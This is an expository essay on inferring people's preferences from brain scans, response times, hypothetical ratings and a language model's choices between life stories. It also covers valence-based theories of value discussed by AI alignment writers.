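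A weak signal can still be useful for checking what people say. In 2009 Ian Krajbich and colleagues applied this idea to public goods, such as the park whose supporters have a reason to misstate its value to them. The researchers told each participant how much a public good was worth to her, so that they knew the true value, and then used brain scans to classify it as high or low. Webb and colleagues give the accuracy as 60%. Participants also had to report the value themselves, and what they paid depended on both the report and the scan.

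An invented example shows why 60% accuracy can be enough. Suppose people who say the park is worth a lot to them pay $2 more in tax, and anyone whose report doesn't match their scan pays a $15 fine. A woman who values the park highly will be fined 40% of the time if she says so, at an average cost of $6, and 60% of the time if she lies, at an average cost of $9. Lying saves her $2 in tax but costs her an average of $3 more in fines, so she does better to tell the truth. The town can give everyone $6 to make up for the fines that honest people pay. In general, the fine has to be more than five times what a lie would save. If the scan were right only 51% of the time, the fine would have to be more than 50 times what a lie would save.

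This is an unusual way to combine stated preferences with another source, because the scan gives people a reason to be honest instead of correcting their answers afterwards. But the town has to know how accurate the scan is, and it can learn this only from people whose true values it already knows. Krajbich's team knew those values because it had assigned them, whereas nobody has assigned people's values for a real park.

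### Forecasting what other people will choose

Some researchers make the stronger claim that brain scans can forecast the behaviour of people outside the scanner better than the scanned people's own choices can. *The prediction of market-level food choices by the neural valuation signal* describes an early example, in which brain activity in a small group correlated with the popularity of songs over the next three years. If they are right, brain data can generalise beyond the people scanned, which is the advantage combined models most need.

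In *When Brain Beats Behavior*, Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson (2017) scanned the brains of 30 people while they looked at 36 documentary projects from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and decided whether to contribute some of their own money. Weeks later, the researchers checked which projects had reached their funding targets. A model based on activity in several areas of the participants' brains classified 59.1% of outcomes correctly. Predictions based on their choices and ratings were correct for 52.9%, which was not significantly better than chance. In a second study, with 32 people and a different set of 36 projects, the figures were 61.1% for brain activity and 55.8% for behaviour.

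Always predicting failure would have matched the 61.1% accuracy in the second study, because 22 of its 36 projects failed. Genevsky and colleagues compared their result with 50%, which is the right comparison only if they first balanced the numbers of successes and failures. They describe doing so for the individual choices, but not for the market outcomes. The first study doesn't have this problem, because exactly half of its projects succeeded, but a simpler rule would have done better there. Projects with a picture of a face were funded 83% of the time, those with a picture of text 50% and those with a picture of a place 17%. Predicting success for faces and failure for places, and guessing for text, would have been right about 72% of the time. Such a rule is easy to find after the fact and may not work on new projects, but it does show that the scanned people's choices were a weak baseline.

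The better evidence comes from one small brain area, the nucleus accumbens, which in both studies was more active for projects that later succeeded. In the first study, this remained true after the researchers accounted for the type of picture.

The results were reversed for individual choices. Participants' ratings predicted their own decisions about funding films with 86.4% accuracy, compared with 57.8% for brain activity. Using both gave 85.7%, so the scans added nothing to the ratings. Participants gave these ratings after making their decisions, which probably made the ratings more accurate predictors.

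In *Brain activity forecasts video engagement in an internet attention market*, Tong, Acikalin and colleagues (2020) ran a similar test with YouTube videos. They scanned 40 people but excluded four from the analysis for moving too much. Participants first saw a thumbnail of each video and said whether they wanted to watch it. Later they watched 32 videos, which they could skip after a few seconds. The researchers compared the results with how often YouTube users had opened each video and how much of it they had watched.

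Participants' brain activity during the first four seconds of a video accounted for about 28% of the variation in how often users had opened it, while their choices from thumbnails accounted for none. But this activity was recorded while participants watched the videos, and they chose from thumbnails in a different task. Brain activity during that task did not forecast how often users had opened the videos either, so the successful forecast may have depended as much on participants watching the video as on measuring their brain activity.

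Participants could stop watching a video whenever they wanted, so Tong and colleagues could compare how much they watched with how much YouTube viewers watched. Participants' behaviour accounted for 35% of the variation in YouTube viewing, while their brain activity accounted for 16%. A model combining behaviour, ratings and brain activity accounted for 51%, but on videos left out of the fitting, its typical error was the same as that of behaviour alone. Tong and colleagues had collected the YouTube figures before the scans, so they were not forecasting in the ordinary sense.

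### A signal that people share

Why might brain activity generalise better than choices? Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025), in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, start from a random utility model in which the value of an option to a person has two parts:

value to this person = value shared with other people + value particular to her

They suggest that activity in the nucleus accumbens reflects an early emotional reaction that people largely share. The medial prefrontal cortex then adds more personal considerations, such as memories and plans, and the final choice depends on both. In a large, representative group, the personal considerations average out. In a small or unusual group they don't, so the group's choices predict other people's choices poorly, but its early emotional reactions should still predict them well.

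To test this, the researchers used scans of 32 people from the crowdfunding research and 33 from the video research. They recruited 2,956 new people online to judge the same crowdfunding projects and 992 to judge the same videos. They then ranked the online participants by how closely they resembled the scanned people in characteristics such as age, education and employment, and compared the most similar quarter with the least similar. The table gives the share of the variation in online choices that each model accounted for.

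| Online group | Scanned people's choices | Their brain activity | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdfunding, everyone | 10% | 25% | 31% |
| Crowdfunding, most similar quarter | 19% | 21% | 36% |
| Crowdfunding, least similar quarter | 8% | 23% | 27% |
| Videos, everyone | 1% | 22% | 23% |
| Videos, most similar quarter | 0% | 19% | 19% |
| Videos, least similar quarter | 4% | 23% | 27% |

The crowdfunding results fit the theory well. Brain activity was about equally informative whether or not the online group resembled the scanned group. Choices were about as informative as brain activity when the groups were similar, but less informative when they weren't. Among the most similar people, both kinds of data together accounted for much more than either alone, as one would hope from a combined model. The video results are harder to interpret, because the scanned people's choices were almost no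 help in predicting what even similar people chose. The 4% for the least similar group comes from a slight tendency to choose the videos that the scanned group had not.

These percentages also describe how well the models fitted 36 projects and 32 videos, not how well they predicted new ones. The brain models used two measurements and the choice models only one, which gives the brain models a small advantage in fit. The gap between brain and behaviour is also uncertain. In the crowdfunding data, the scanned people's choices only narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and a result that just misses that threshold may not differ much from one that just meets it.

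The online groups' choices correlated only weakly with outcomes on the real websites (0.12 for crowdfunding and 0.24 for videos). The researchers suggest that differences in the tasks and samples may explain this. For example, the online participants only had to pick the project they preferred from each pair, while Kickstarter users had to pay. It is therefore unclear which population's wishes the brain activity forecasts.

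The size of the shared signal also matters. Genevsky and colleagues report that responses in the nucleus accumbens were correlated across people, with a coefficient of 0.44 in the crowdfunding data, compared with 0.27 in the medial prefrontal cortex. This sounds like substantial agreement between individuals, but the 0.44 seems to be the reliability of the whole group's average, because it closely matches what the usual formula for that quantity gives with their test statistic. The standard way to convert the reliability R of an average over k people into the correlation r between two of them is

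r = R / (k − (k − 1)R)

With R = 0.44 and k = 32, r is only about 0.02. So two people's scans would have almost nothing in common, and the shared reaction would appear only after averaging over dozens of people. An average can help someone plan an advertising campaign, but it is much less useful for working out what one person wants, particularly if her preferences are unusual.

### Noise, analysts and cost

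Small samples are the most common criticism of these experiments. Genevsky and colleagues estimated how many people a forecast needs by repeatedly drawing smaller groups from their data. The link between brain activity and online choices typically became statistically significant with 14 people for crowdfunding and 23 for videos, and they suggest that 20 to 25 people may be enough. But a market forecast also depends on the number of options tested. Scanning another hundred people would measure the average response to the same 36 projects more precisely, but it wouldn't show whether the relationship holds for other projects.

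Researchers also doubt whether repeated scans give consistent results. In 2020 Maxwell Elliott and colleagues combined 90 experiments in which people had repeated a task in the scanner, and found an average reliability of about 0.40. This is lower than the 0.61 for people's ratings of their own willingness to take risks, but higher than the 0.25 for laboratory tasks. Low reliability makes it harder to use a scan to tell whether one person is more impulsive than another.

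Elliott's figure is less damaging to the experiments with snacks and crowdfunding, because it describes how well scans tell people apart. If everyone responds strongly to chocolate and weakly to celery, a scan will distinguish the foods well but the people poorly. Researchers studying choice need to distinguish between options, and they can reduce the noise by showing each option several times or averaging over people. But scans are also noisy when used to compare options. Webb and colleagues found what they call a startling degree of measurement error in responses to the 20 consumer items.

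Noise in a measurement makes its relationship with choices look weaker than it is. In a simple linear model with one predictor,

estimated weight = true weight × S / (S + N)

where S is how much the true activity varies between options and N is the variance of the error. If the error varies three times as much as the activity, the estimated weight will be a quarter of the true one. So some of the brain's poor record in predicting choices may be due to the scanner, and better scanners could improve it. The formula also means that a researcher can't conclude that an area has nothing to do with value because its activity fails to predict choices.

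Analysts must choose how to correct a scan for head movement, how much to smooth the image, which areas to include and what threshold counts as a response. In a 2020 study by Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues, 70 teams tested the same nine hypotheses on the same scans. No two teams analysed the data in the same way, and their conclusions varied considerably. A researcher who tried several methods and published the most striking result could easily mislead people without intending to.

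Testing a model on held-out choices gives some protection, and so does choosing the brain areas in advance, as Genevsky and colleagues did. Smith and colleagues tried several rules for deciding which voxels to consider but used the same rule for all their main results, so they reported 73% for the group ratings when another rule would have given 77%. Neither precaution is sufficient, though. The misleading result of over 80% in the snack experiment came from held-out choices, and the researchers caught it only because the number looked suspicious.

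The most practical objection is that scanning is slow and expensive. Recording one person's responses to 100 snacks took about an hour in the scanner, and almost a quarter of the people scanned moved too much to be included. A survey could collect 100 ratings from one person in a few minutes. Tong and colleagues argue that a slightly better forecast might still be worth the money in a market as large as YouTube's. Smith and colleagues hope that scans will help researchers identify cheaper physical signs of preference, such as changes in pupil size.

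### What the predictor learns from

Researchers can interpret a pattern of brain activity as wanting or not wanting something only after they fit a model to choices, ratings or market outcomes. In *Is the whole the sum of its parts?*, an imaging study of how people value bundles of consumer goods, participants first bid on the goods. In the scanner, they then chose between goods and a sum of money equal to the median of their own bids, so their bids determined what the researchers compared.

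Suppose researchers scanned the smoker while showing her pictures of cigarettes, nicotine gum and other products. A model fitted to her purchases would rely on brain activity associated with buying, and would probably rank cigarettes first. A model fitted to her answers about which products she would like to give up would rely on different activity, and might rank cigarettes last. Both models could predict held-out data well, but they would disagree about the same scan because her answers conflict with her purchases.

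The model also reproduces any systematic error in its training data. If researchers fit it to survey answers that overstate what people pay, it will overstate it too, however good the scanner is. They can avoid this by fitting it to purchases or other real choices, as Smith and colleagues did when predicting individuals' choices. But then the model will reproduce any mistakes in those choices, such as those caused by false beliefs about a product's safety, and treat them as preferences.

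Using real purchases also brings back the problem of new conditions. Nobody buys a pristine coastline, so a model of what people would pay for one has to be fitted to things they do buy. The snack experiment tested models on new snacks and new people, but not on a different kind of good. A model fitted to snacks might be detecting appetite, which helps predict choices between crisps and chocolate but not what people would pay for a coastline.

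Researchers could instead fit the model only to choices they have reason to trust. They might use decisions the smoker makes when she is well informed, well rested and wearing a nicotine patch, and then use her scans to predict her other choices in that state. This could be more useful than a model of everything she buys, and it might work for products she has never considered in that state. But scans can't show which of her choices deserve that trust, so the researchers would have to make the same kind of normative assumption as an analyst who has only her words and purchases.

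## Response times and other measurements besides choices

Recording how long a person takes to choose is much cheaper than scanning their brain. People tend to choose quickly when they like one option much more than the other, and slowly when the two are close. So they spend the most time on decisions where they have the least to lose. Psychologists knew this pattern from tasks with right answers, such as saying which of two numbers is larger. It also holds for choices between gambles and for matters of taste, as a 1937 experiment on favourite colours found. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) suggest that the brain probably needs longer to tell close values apart, and they use the pattern to infer preferences from choices and response times together.

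### Evidence that builds up to a threshold

The drift-diffusion model describes how this could happen. Suppose the smoker is choosing between cigarettes and nicotine gum. Her evidence starts at zero and moves up and down at random as she thinks about the taste, the price and her cough. It also drifts towards the option she values more, at a speed v that represents the difference in utility. She takes the cigarettes if the evidence reaches a threshold b, and the gum if it reaches −b. If the random movement has a standard size, then

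P(cigarettes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2bv))

average time = b(2P − 1) / v

where P is the probability in the first line. That line is the logit formula again, with 2b in place of the scale parameter. The table applies both formulas to three invented cases.

| Drift v | Threshold b | Chooses cigarettes | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.9 seconds |
| 2 | 1 | 98% | 0.5 seconds |
| 0.25 | 2 | 73% | 3.7 seconds |

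In the first and last cases, the smoker makes the same choices equally often. But in the last case, her preference for cigarettes is half as strong, and she waits for twice as much evidence before deciding. Choices alone can't distinguish a careful chooser with a weak preference from a hasty one with a stronger preference, but response times can, because the careful chooser takes four times as long.

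Response times could help with combined models, which use a scale parameter to allow for survey answers being noisier than real choices. Response times should be short if the extra noise comes from respondents rushing, but may not be if it comes from confusion about the scenarios. An analyst could therefore test an explanation for the noise with data she didn't use to estimate the scale parameter.

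### When times reveal a preference

A person can choose one option more often but prefer the other on average if noise is asymmetric. Economists usually rule this out by assuming that noise is symmetric. Suppose the smoker chooses gum 60 times out of 100, each time because she likes it better at that moment by 1 point. The other 40 times, she likes cigarettes better by 3 points. On average, she prefers cigarettes by (40 × 3 − 60 × 1) / 100 = 0.6 points.

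If the analyst assumes only that the noise averages zero, and nothing about its shape, choice frequencies can't reveal which option a person prefers. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues note that specialists already knew this. Their own theorem gives a condition under which choices and response times together do reveal a preference. Let p be the probability of choosing x over y, and let F_x(t) and F_y(t) be the shares of x choices and y choices that the person makes within t seconds. She prefers x, or is indifferent, if

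F_y(t) ≤ [p / (1 − p)] × F_x(t) for every time t

Multiplying both sides by 1 − p makes the inequality easier to interpret. It means that by any deadline the analyst picks, the person has chosen x at least as often as y. The table shows invented data for two smokers who each chose gum 60 times and cigarettes 40 times.

| Choices made within | 1 second | 2 seconds | 4 seconds | Any time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
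| First smoker, gum | 15 | 35 | 52 | 60 |
| First smoker, cigarettes | 8 | 22 | 34 | 40 |
| Second smoker, gum | 5 | 20 | 45 | 60 |
| Second smoker, cigarettes | 20 | 32 | 38 | 40 |

Gum is ahead at every deadline for the first smoker, so she prefers gum. For the second smoker, cigarettes are ahead at first and gum later, so the theorem doesn't show which she prefers. This second smoker may be like the one who usually takes gum but likes cigarettes much more when she does choose them.

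The proof relies on the fact that the average advantage of x over y equals

∫₀^∞ [P(x is ahead by more than s) − P(y is ahead by more than s)] ds

where s is the size of the advantage at the moment of choice. If bigger advantages produce faster choices, the choices made before a given deadline are those in which one option was ahead by more than some amount s. If x leads at every deadline, the expression in brackets is never negative, so the average can't be negative either. The analyst doesn't need to know which deadline corresponds to which s.

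The condition has to hold for very long deadlines too, so response times can never show that a person prefers the option she chooses less often. They can only support the majority choice, leave the question open or break an exact tie. Data from a drift-diffusion model, or from a logit model in which closer choices take longer, always satisfy the condition for the preferred option. An analyst who believes in either model therefore loses nothing by using the theorem. If a large data set fails the condition in both directions, she learns that something in her model is wrong. Response times can thus contradict an assumption that choices alone could not test.

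The theorem replaces assumptions about the shape of the noise with an assumption about speed. The chosen option's advantage at the moment of choice has to determine how fast the person chooses, by the same rule whichever option she takes. In many cases, random delays don't invalidate the result if they are unrelated to her preferences. But if the smoker reaches for her usual packet out of habit, an analyst using the theorem will mistake her speed for a strong liking. If she is fast because she craves a cigarette, the analyst still needs a normative assumption about whether to count the craving.

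### Predicting choices outside the data

Response times can also help predict choices between options a person has never compared. Suppose she quickly chooses crisps over raisins, and slowly chooses nuts over raisins. She probably likes crisps much more than raisins and nuts only a little more, so she will probably choose crisps over nuts.

The analyst can find the response time within which the person chooses crisps on half the occasions when she is offered crisps or raisins. If she chooses crisps on 80% of these occasions, she makes 62.5% of her crisps choices within that time, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The analyst does the same for nuts and raisins, and the person prefers whichever of crisps and nuts has the shorter time. This works if the noise is symmetric, whatever its exact shape.

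Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani's *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times* tested the method on two experiments in which 60 and 30 people chose repeatedly between lotteries. The method used choices involving one reference lottery to predict choices between the others. It predicted 76% of choices correctly in one experiment and 72% in the other, while none of four standard models exceeded 60%. It had earlier predicted 81% of choices between snacks correctly.

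These results don't isolate what the response times contributed, because the standard models also assumed a particular formula for how people value money. A simpler method would rank the lotteries by how often people chose each one over the reference lottery. The advantage disappeared when Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani predicted how often people would make each choice. Those predictions required a stronger assumption about noise. In each experiment, at least one standard model then had a smaller average error, but no standard model did in both.

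Clithero (2018), in *Improving out-of-sample predictions using response times*, compared a drift-diffusion model fitted to choices and response times with a logistic model fitted only to choices. The drift-diffusion model predicted choices outside the fitted data better in both of his experiments, and also predicted how long those choices would take. The basic version of the model reduces to a logit without response times, so the improvement probably came from including them. On Clithero's food data, the predicted choice frequencies were still off by about 21 percentage points on average.

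Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, fitted a model to 100 of each participant's choices between money now and more money later, along with the response times, and used it to predict another 40 choices. Its average error rate was 6%, lower than that of a model fitted only to choices. Including response times also raised the estimates of participants' patience.

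Those 40 choices came from the same experiment as the other 100, so predicting them is an easier test than predicting choices under new conditions. *Using Process Data to Improve Choice Predictions* describes consumer experiments closer to the harder test. A drift-diffusion model forecast better than a standard logit for new consumers and new choice environments, and its advantage was larger for new people than for held-out choices by the same people.

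### Weighing many people's preferences

AI companies train chatbots partly on people's judgements of which of two answers is better, and usually fit one logit model to everyone's judgements. A single model can misrepresent what people want on average. Suppose 70% of raters slightly prefer answer A, with a drift of 0.5, and 30% strongly prefer answer B, with a drift of 2 in the other direction. If everyone has a threshold of 1, raters choose A about 52% of the time, but the average drift favours B, because 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 2 = −0.25.

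*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proves that raters' average preference can be recovered from response times even if each rater is anonymous and answers only once. In the example, the raters who strongly prefer B usually answer in about half the time the others take. The method weights each choice according to its speed, so that the estimate is correct on average for any mix of drifts. It also estimates the shared threshold from the response times.

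The gain on real data was small. The researchers used 13,793 choices between money now and money later by 98 people. They scored each estimate by how closely its relative weights on the attributes matched an average of models fitted to each person separately, with 1 being a perfect match. Their method scored about 0.998 and the ordinary logit about 0.994. The separate models used only choices, so the test doesn't show which estimate was closer to what people truly wanted.

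A more basic difficulty is that the method assumes everyone has the same threshold. A rater who answers quickly because she is impatient will seem to care a great deal, so her opinion will count for more. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) suggest comparing response times only within groups of similar judgements, such as those by one person. In simulations, ResponseRank needed 61–83% as much data as an ordinary model to perform equally well. But the simulated response times were designed to depend on the strength of preference, so the result doesn't show how well ResponseRank would work with real raters.

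Response times may also improve ordinary surveys. In *Time is knowledge*, Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2026) work out what researchers can infer from response times about hidden quantities such as happiness and willingness to pay. A 2024 version of the paper used response-time data to support the common belief that extra income adds less to happiness as people get richer.

### Predicting reactions from several ratings

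The economist Douglas Bernheim and colleagues use the same strategy as the snack-scanning experiment, but with several kinds of hypothetical rating instead of scans. They first find how the ratings relate to real choices. They then collect ratings under a new price or policy and use that relationship to predict its effect.

Suppose a shop sells many snacks, and an analyst finds that

share who buy = 0.5 × share who say they would buy − 0.05 × approval rating

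where the approval rating, from 0 to 3, measures how much people think others would admire the purchase. If 40% say they would buy crisps, which have an approval rating of 0, the rule predicts that 20% will. If 60% say they would buy a fruit bar with an approval rating of 2, it also predicts 20%. The second rating helps to identify products for which people exaggerate to look good. If only 30% say they would buy crisps at a higher price, the rule predicts that sales will fall to 15%, even if the shop has never charged that price.

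The rule corrects what people say, but it need not be ad hoc, because the analyst fits it once to many products and can test it on other products. The approval rating also adds information if it improves predictions for products left out of the fitting.

Méango and colleagues point out that a 2021 paper by Bernheim's team assumes a change in conditions affects real choices only through what people state. This could fail if a shop moved its crisps next to the till, because people might give the same ratings as before but buy more on impulse. Jeffrey Naecker has tested whether hypothetical ratings can predict organ donation, a harder subject than snacks because most countries ban the sale of organs, so there are no ordinary purchases to learn from. A rule fitted to shopping could easily go wrong there, since people have more reason to look generous when talking about donating an organ than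 about crisps.

### A language model's choices between lives

Some preferences, such as how much income a person would give up for a longer life, are hard to study by any of these methods. Abdel Haq and colleagues showed Americans pairs of life stories, each a few paragraphs long, and asked, "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" They then gave the same pairs to GPT-5.4, OpenAI's most advanced language model at the time.

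The researchers started with 28 stories and randomly varied details such as income, age at death and hardship at work. This let them estimate how much each detail mattered separately from the rest of the story. The main analysis used 29,748 choices by 2,907 people, weighted to resemble the adult population. GPT-5.4 made each choice twice, once immediately and once after reasoning. The table converts the reported correlations and weights into simpler figures.

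| | People | GPT-5.4, immediate answer | GPT-5.4, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a randomly chosen person | 61% | 66% | 68% |
| Same choice when asked again | 74% | 92% | 94% |
| Weight on longevity relative to income (people = 1) | 1 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Weight on hardship relative to income (people = 1) | 1 | 0.7 | 1.8 |

GPT-5.4 therefore predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. One person's choice is a poor predictor of another's. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that people answered as if at random 30% of the time, and that on average 20% truly preferred the less popular life. A model that usually picks the more popular life will predict better than a random person's choice, even if it knows nothing about the individual. Taking the majority answer from several people would help for the same reason.

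The model seemed able to identify the more popular life. The researchers estimate that it matched the majority's true preference 86% of the time when answering immediately and 92% after reasoning, though both figures have a standard error of about 12 percentage points. Its valuations of the 28 basic stories also closely tracked people's, especially when it answered immediately. Reasoning made its choices more accurate but its trade-offs between money and longevity less accurate, so an analyst who checked only the choices would have chosen the version that was worse at valuing an extra year of life.

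GPT-5.4 can't have memorised the survey results, because the researchers collected its answers before publishing the results. It may have learned what people value from novels, obituaries and online discussions, or from human feedback during training. It may also have learned which lives sound good when described in writing, which could influence the survey respondents too. Abdel Haq and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet tell whether such models recover preferences or reproduce people's biases. The model also had its own biases. When it answered immediately, the order of the stories affected its choices about five times as much as it affected people's, and in the opposite direction.

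The model's answers can add information about what people would typically say, particularly where surveys are expensive or impossible. They are weaker evidence that what people say is right, because the researchers checked them against hypothetical choices, and the model and the survey could be wrong in the same way.

The answers also provide little information about any one person. The researchers gave GPT-5.4 each respondent's age, gender and family situation, then added their answers to eight questions about attitudes to things like money, risk and longevity. Neither step meaningfully improved the results.

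## Whether a brain signal can show what a person prefers

Researchers who scan people's brains to predict their choices can judge a model by whether its predictions come true. Some writers on AI alignment hope to go further and learn from the brain what people want when neither their words nor their choices are reliable. The doctor would then no longer have to choose between what the smoker said in her interview and what her receipts show she bought.

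### Why look there

People are poor observers of their own minds. *The limits of introspection* draws on a paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who concluded that people asked to explain their behaviour mostly apply a theory about what usually causes such behaviour. Participants in the card-trick experiment who praised the earrings on a face they had rejected may have been doing this. Luke Muehlhauser doubted that either introspection or behaviour alone would reveal people's desires. In *The Neuroscience of Desire* (2011), he wrote that economics might be reducible to psychology, and psychology to neuroscience.

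In the discussion of *Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1*, Gordon Worley gives another reason to use brain data, which is that people have latent preferences that no situation has yet brought out. Behaviour can't reveal these preferences in advance, but the process that will generate them may already exist and be possible to study. If so, brain data would help most in new situations, where models of choice are weakest.

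Rohin Shah replied that the process that produces something can be harder to model than the thing itself. For example, it is much easier to predict people by studying them than by studying how they evolved. Worley agreed that the work would be harder but expected the easier approaches to fail.

### Adding up valence

Worley's *Values, Valence, and Alignment* (2019) proposes a simple model. Let x be a possible state of the world, and H(x) that state as the smoker perceives it. Many systems in her brain respond to what she perceives, each producing some amount of positive or negative valence, v. A function A combines these amounts into one number:

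p(x) = A(v₁(H(x)), v₂(H(x)), …, v_n(H(x)))

A person prefers x to y when p(x) is greater than p(y). Suppose that when she thinks of lighting a cigarette, one system responds to the nicotine with +5, another to her cough with −2, and a third to her family's disapproval with −1. If A adds these responses, p(smoking) is 2, and she prefers smoking to anything with a lower value.

The model gives every possible state of the world a number, so it ranks all of them. Worley is unsure whether this is a strength, since nobody could compare them all. The model describes preferences at a single moment and does not define ideal preferences.

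The philosopher Peter Carruthers supplied much of the evidence in a 2018 paper that Worley quotes at length. All emotions and bodily feelings have positive or negative valence, which a single network of brain areas appears to process. The painkiller Tylenol dulls grief and pleasure as well as physical pain, and a moderate pain can even feel pleasant to someone who expected a worse one. If one mechanism handles such different feelings, it could explain how people compare things as different as a cigarette and a clear conscience.

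Carruthers and Worley disagree about what valence is. Carruthers thinks it represents value, much as seeing red represents a colour. Worley thinks valence comes first, and that what people call their values is their experience of the brain combining valence signals. Worley calls the argument for this view a sketch, and the model a bet that neuroscience will confirm it.

The disagreement affects what the smoker's doctor can conclude from the signal. *On Valence* (Carruthers, 2023) argues that valence represents adaptive value, roughly what is good or bad for an organism in evolutionary terms. Representations can be wrong, so the smoker's craving might be something like an optical illusion. An accurate reading of it would tell the doctor how good a cigarette seems to the smoker, but not whether she is right. On Worley's view, there is no independent value for the signal to misrepresent, so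 only her other valence signals can count against the craving.

Valence also depends on what people believe. Carruthers notes that expecting a wine to taste good makes it taste better, and that jumping from an aeroplane may be terrifying or exhilarating depending on whether the person believes she has a working parachute. A smoker who wrongly thinks one brand is safer may therefore enjoy it more, and a brain scan would reflect the same false belief as her words and purchases.

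Researchers would also need to know the function A. Bernheim (2008), in *Neuroeconomics*, doubts that they could find it by observing the brain, because the brain may have no single place where all the signals come together. In that case, researchers would have to choose their own rule for combining the signals. They would need another rule for combining moments. The table uses invented totals for the smoker.

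| | Valence today | Valence later | Sum | Sum with later valence at half weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 3 | −4 | −1 | 1 |
| Don't smoke | −2 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

If today's and tomorrow's feelings count equally, she is better off not smoking, but if tomorrow's count half as much, she is better off smoking, even though the scanner measured the same feelings in both cases. Today's reading may also include some dread of tomorrow's cough, in which case adding tomorrow's valence would count part of the cough's unpleasantness twice.

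### Refusing heroin

A reader of *Values, Valence, and Alignment* objected that valence shapes what people want without being what they aim at. Most people would refuse a drug that produced more positive valence than anything else in their lives, though they would probably want it if they had grown up on it. The reader concluded that the refusal is a genuine human preference, and that researchers would have to study behaviour to find it, with all the philosophical problems that involves.

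A defender of valence could answer that people refuse heroin because the thought of becoming an addict feels bad. This is plausible, since Carruthers describes people making decisions by imagining the alternatives and responding to each. But researchers would then have to count a person's response to the idea of heroin and ignore the response to heroin itself, and they couldn't tell from the signals which response shows what the person prefers.

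Another reader, replying to Worley's research agenda, accepted that the brain plausibly uses something like valence to rate most decisions, but denied that valence was the same thing as human values. The reader argued that words such as "taste" and "intention" describe patterns in a person's whole life, much as "cold front" describes a pattern in the weather and not a property of any air molecule. Worley answered that values are partly a problem for neuroscience, and that studying the higher level alone would not be enough. *Valence & Normativity*, a later essay, treats valence as the raw material of every desire and value, but concedes that valence doesn't tell us everything about them, just as atoms make up everything around us without telling us all there is to know about it.

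### Why believe the technician?

Suppose a technician tells the smoker that, according to her scan, she really wants to go on smoking, and she says she doesn't. The technician needs a reason to trust the scan over what she says. The meaning of "want" doesn't provide one, because people normally learn what someone wants from what she says and does. If the technician replies that the scan matches what the smoker would choose after calm reflection, then the standard is that choice, and the scan is a way of estimating it.

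The same difficulty would arise if planners designed a town to suit its residents' brain scans and wanted to know whether they had succeeded. If they had turned to scans because they distrusted both what people say and what people do, they couldn't rely on asking residents or on seeing whether they moved away. More scans couldn't show whether scans measure preferences correctly. A rise in suicides would reveal a disaster, but suicide rates wouldn't distinguish a good town from a mediocre one.

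Bernheim makes a related argument that any brain measure of well-being is a proxy for something else. Researchers can show that the measure tracks this other thing only if they can observe it. If they can, they should treat it as the standard and use the brain measure only when they lack data on it. Bernheim's own standard is choice, because one can defer to a person's choices simply because they are hers.

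This argument might also have ruled out using thermometers to correct our sense of touch. Before thermometers, people judged heat by touch. They came to trust the first instruments because the readings agreed with touch in obvious cases, and scientists later relied on them to correct touch in less obvious ones. People could perhaps come to trust a brain measure in the same way, starting with cases where a person's words and choices agree and nobody suspects a mistake. But thermometers became convincing partly because different kinds gave similar readings. Measures of risk preference barely correlate with one another, so a brain measure that agreed with one of them would disagree with most of the rest.

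### One scale or many

Worley's model assumes that the brain puts very different things on a single scale. Neuroscientists call this a common currency, and Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher argued for it in a 2012 review. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (Walasek and Brown, 2023) summarises the evidence before disputing it. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the nearby orbitofrontal cortex and the striatum varies with how much people value money, smells, tastes, attractive faces and natural scenery. In a 2010 experiment, activity in one of these areas tracked the rate at which people would trade money for a look at an attractive face.

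But signals for other things, such as attention or effort, would also correlate with value, because people pay more attention to what they like and reach for it more vigorously. Hayden and Niv, in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2021), argue that the brain may not normally compute values at all. They compare choice to a swarm of bees looking for a new home. Sites differ in about 20 ways that matter, but each scout checks only three or four of these, and badly, before recruiting others. The number of bees supporting a site will correlate with its quality, even though no bee has calculated the site's value.

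A brain could also learn what to do without storing what each option is worth. Suppose four buttons deliver 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. Some standard learning algorithms strengthen whichever action turns out better than expected, and can end up with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. The learner then always presses the third button, which is one of the best, but the weights don't show that the fourth is just as good or that the second is better than the first.

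Hayden and Niv cite some evidence that people learn like this. In a 2015 experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues, participants learned which of two options brought rewards more often, and which of two others brought punishments less often. Later they chose between the worse of the rewarding options and the better of the punishing ones. They tended to pick the punishing one, presumably because they had got used to choosing it. On a scale of value, it would have ranked below any option that brought rewards.

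These findings show that people can choose without a common currency, but they don't rule out that the brain sometimes uses one. Hayden and Niv accept that it can calculate values when it needs to, and they propose a way to test whether neurons represent value on a single scale. If neurons do, their response to two new offers of 0.1 ml of juice together should resemble their response to a single offer of 0.2 ml. Hayden and Niv knew of nobody who had tried this test.

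Walasek and Brown go further and suggest that no overall scale exists. People compare options on particular values, such as comfort or economy, but have no set rate for trading one off against another. They can still choose, for instance by counting how many comparisons each option wins. But this method can produce circular preferences, as with the three apartments in this table.

| | Where it is | How big it is | What it costs |
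|---|---|---|---|
| First apartment | best | middle | worst |
| Second apartment | middle | worst | best |
| Third apartment | worst | best | middle |

Suppose someone is comparing three apartments. The first beats the second on location and size, the second beats the third on location and rent, and the third beats the first on rent and size. If she always chose the apartment that was better on more attributes, her choices would violate transitivity, so no utility function could describe them. The smoker may also lack a consistent ranking if she thinks about taste at the shop and health in the interview. Even a scanner that measured both concerns perfectly might not detect an overall value that combines them.

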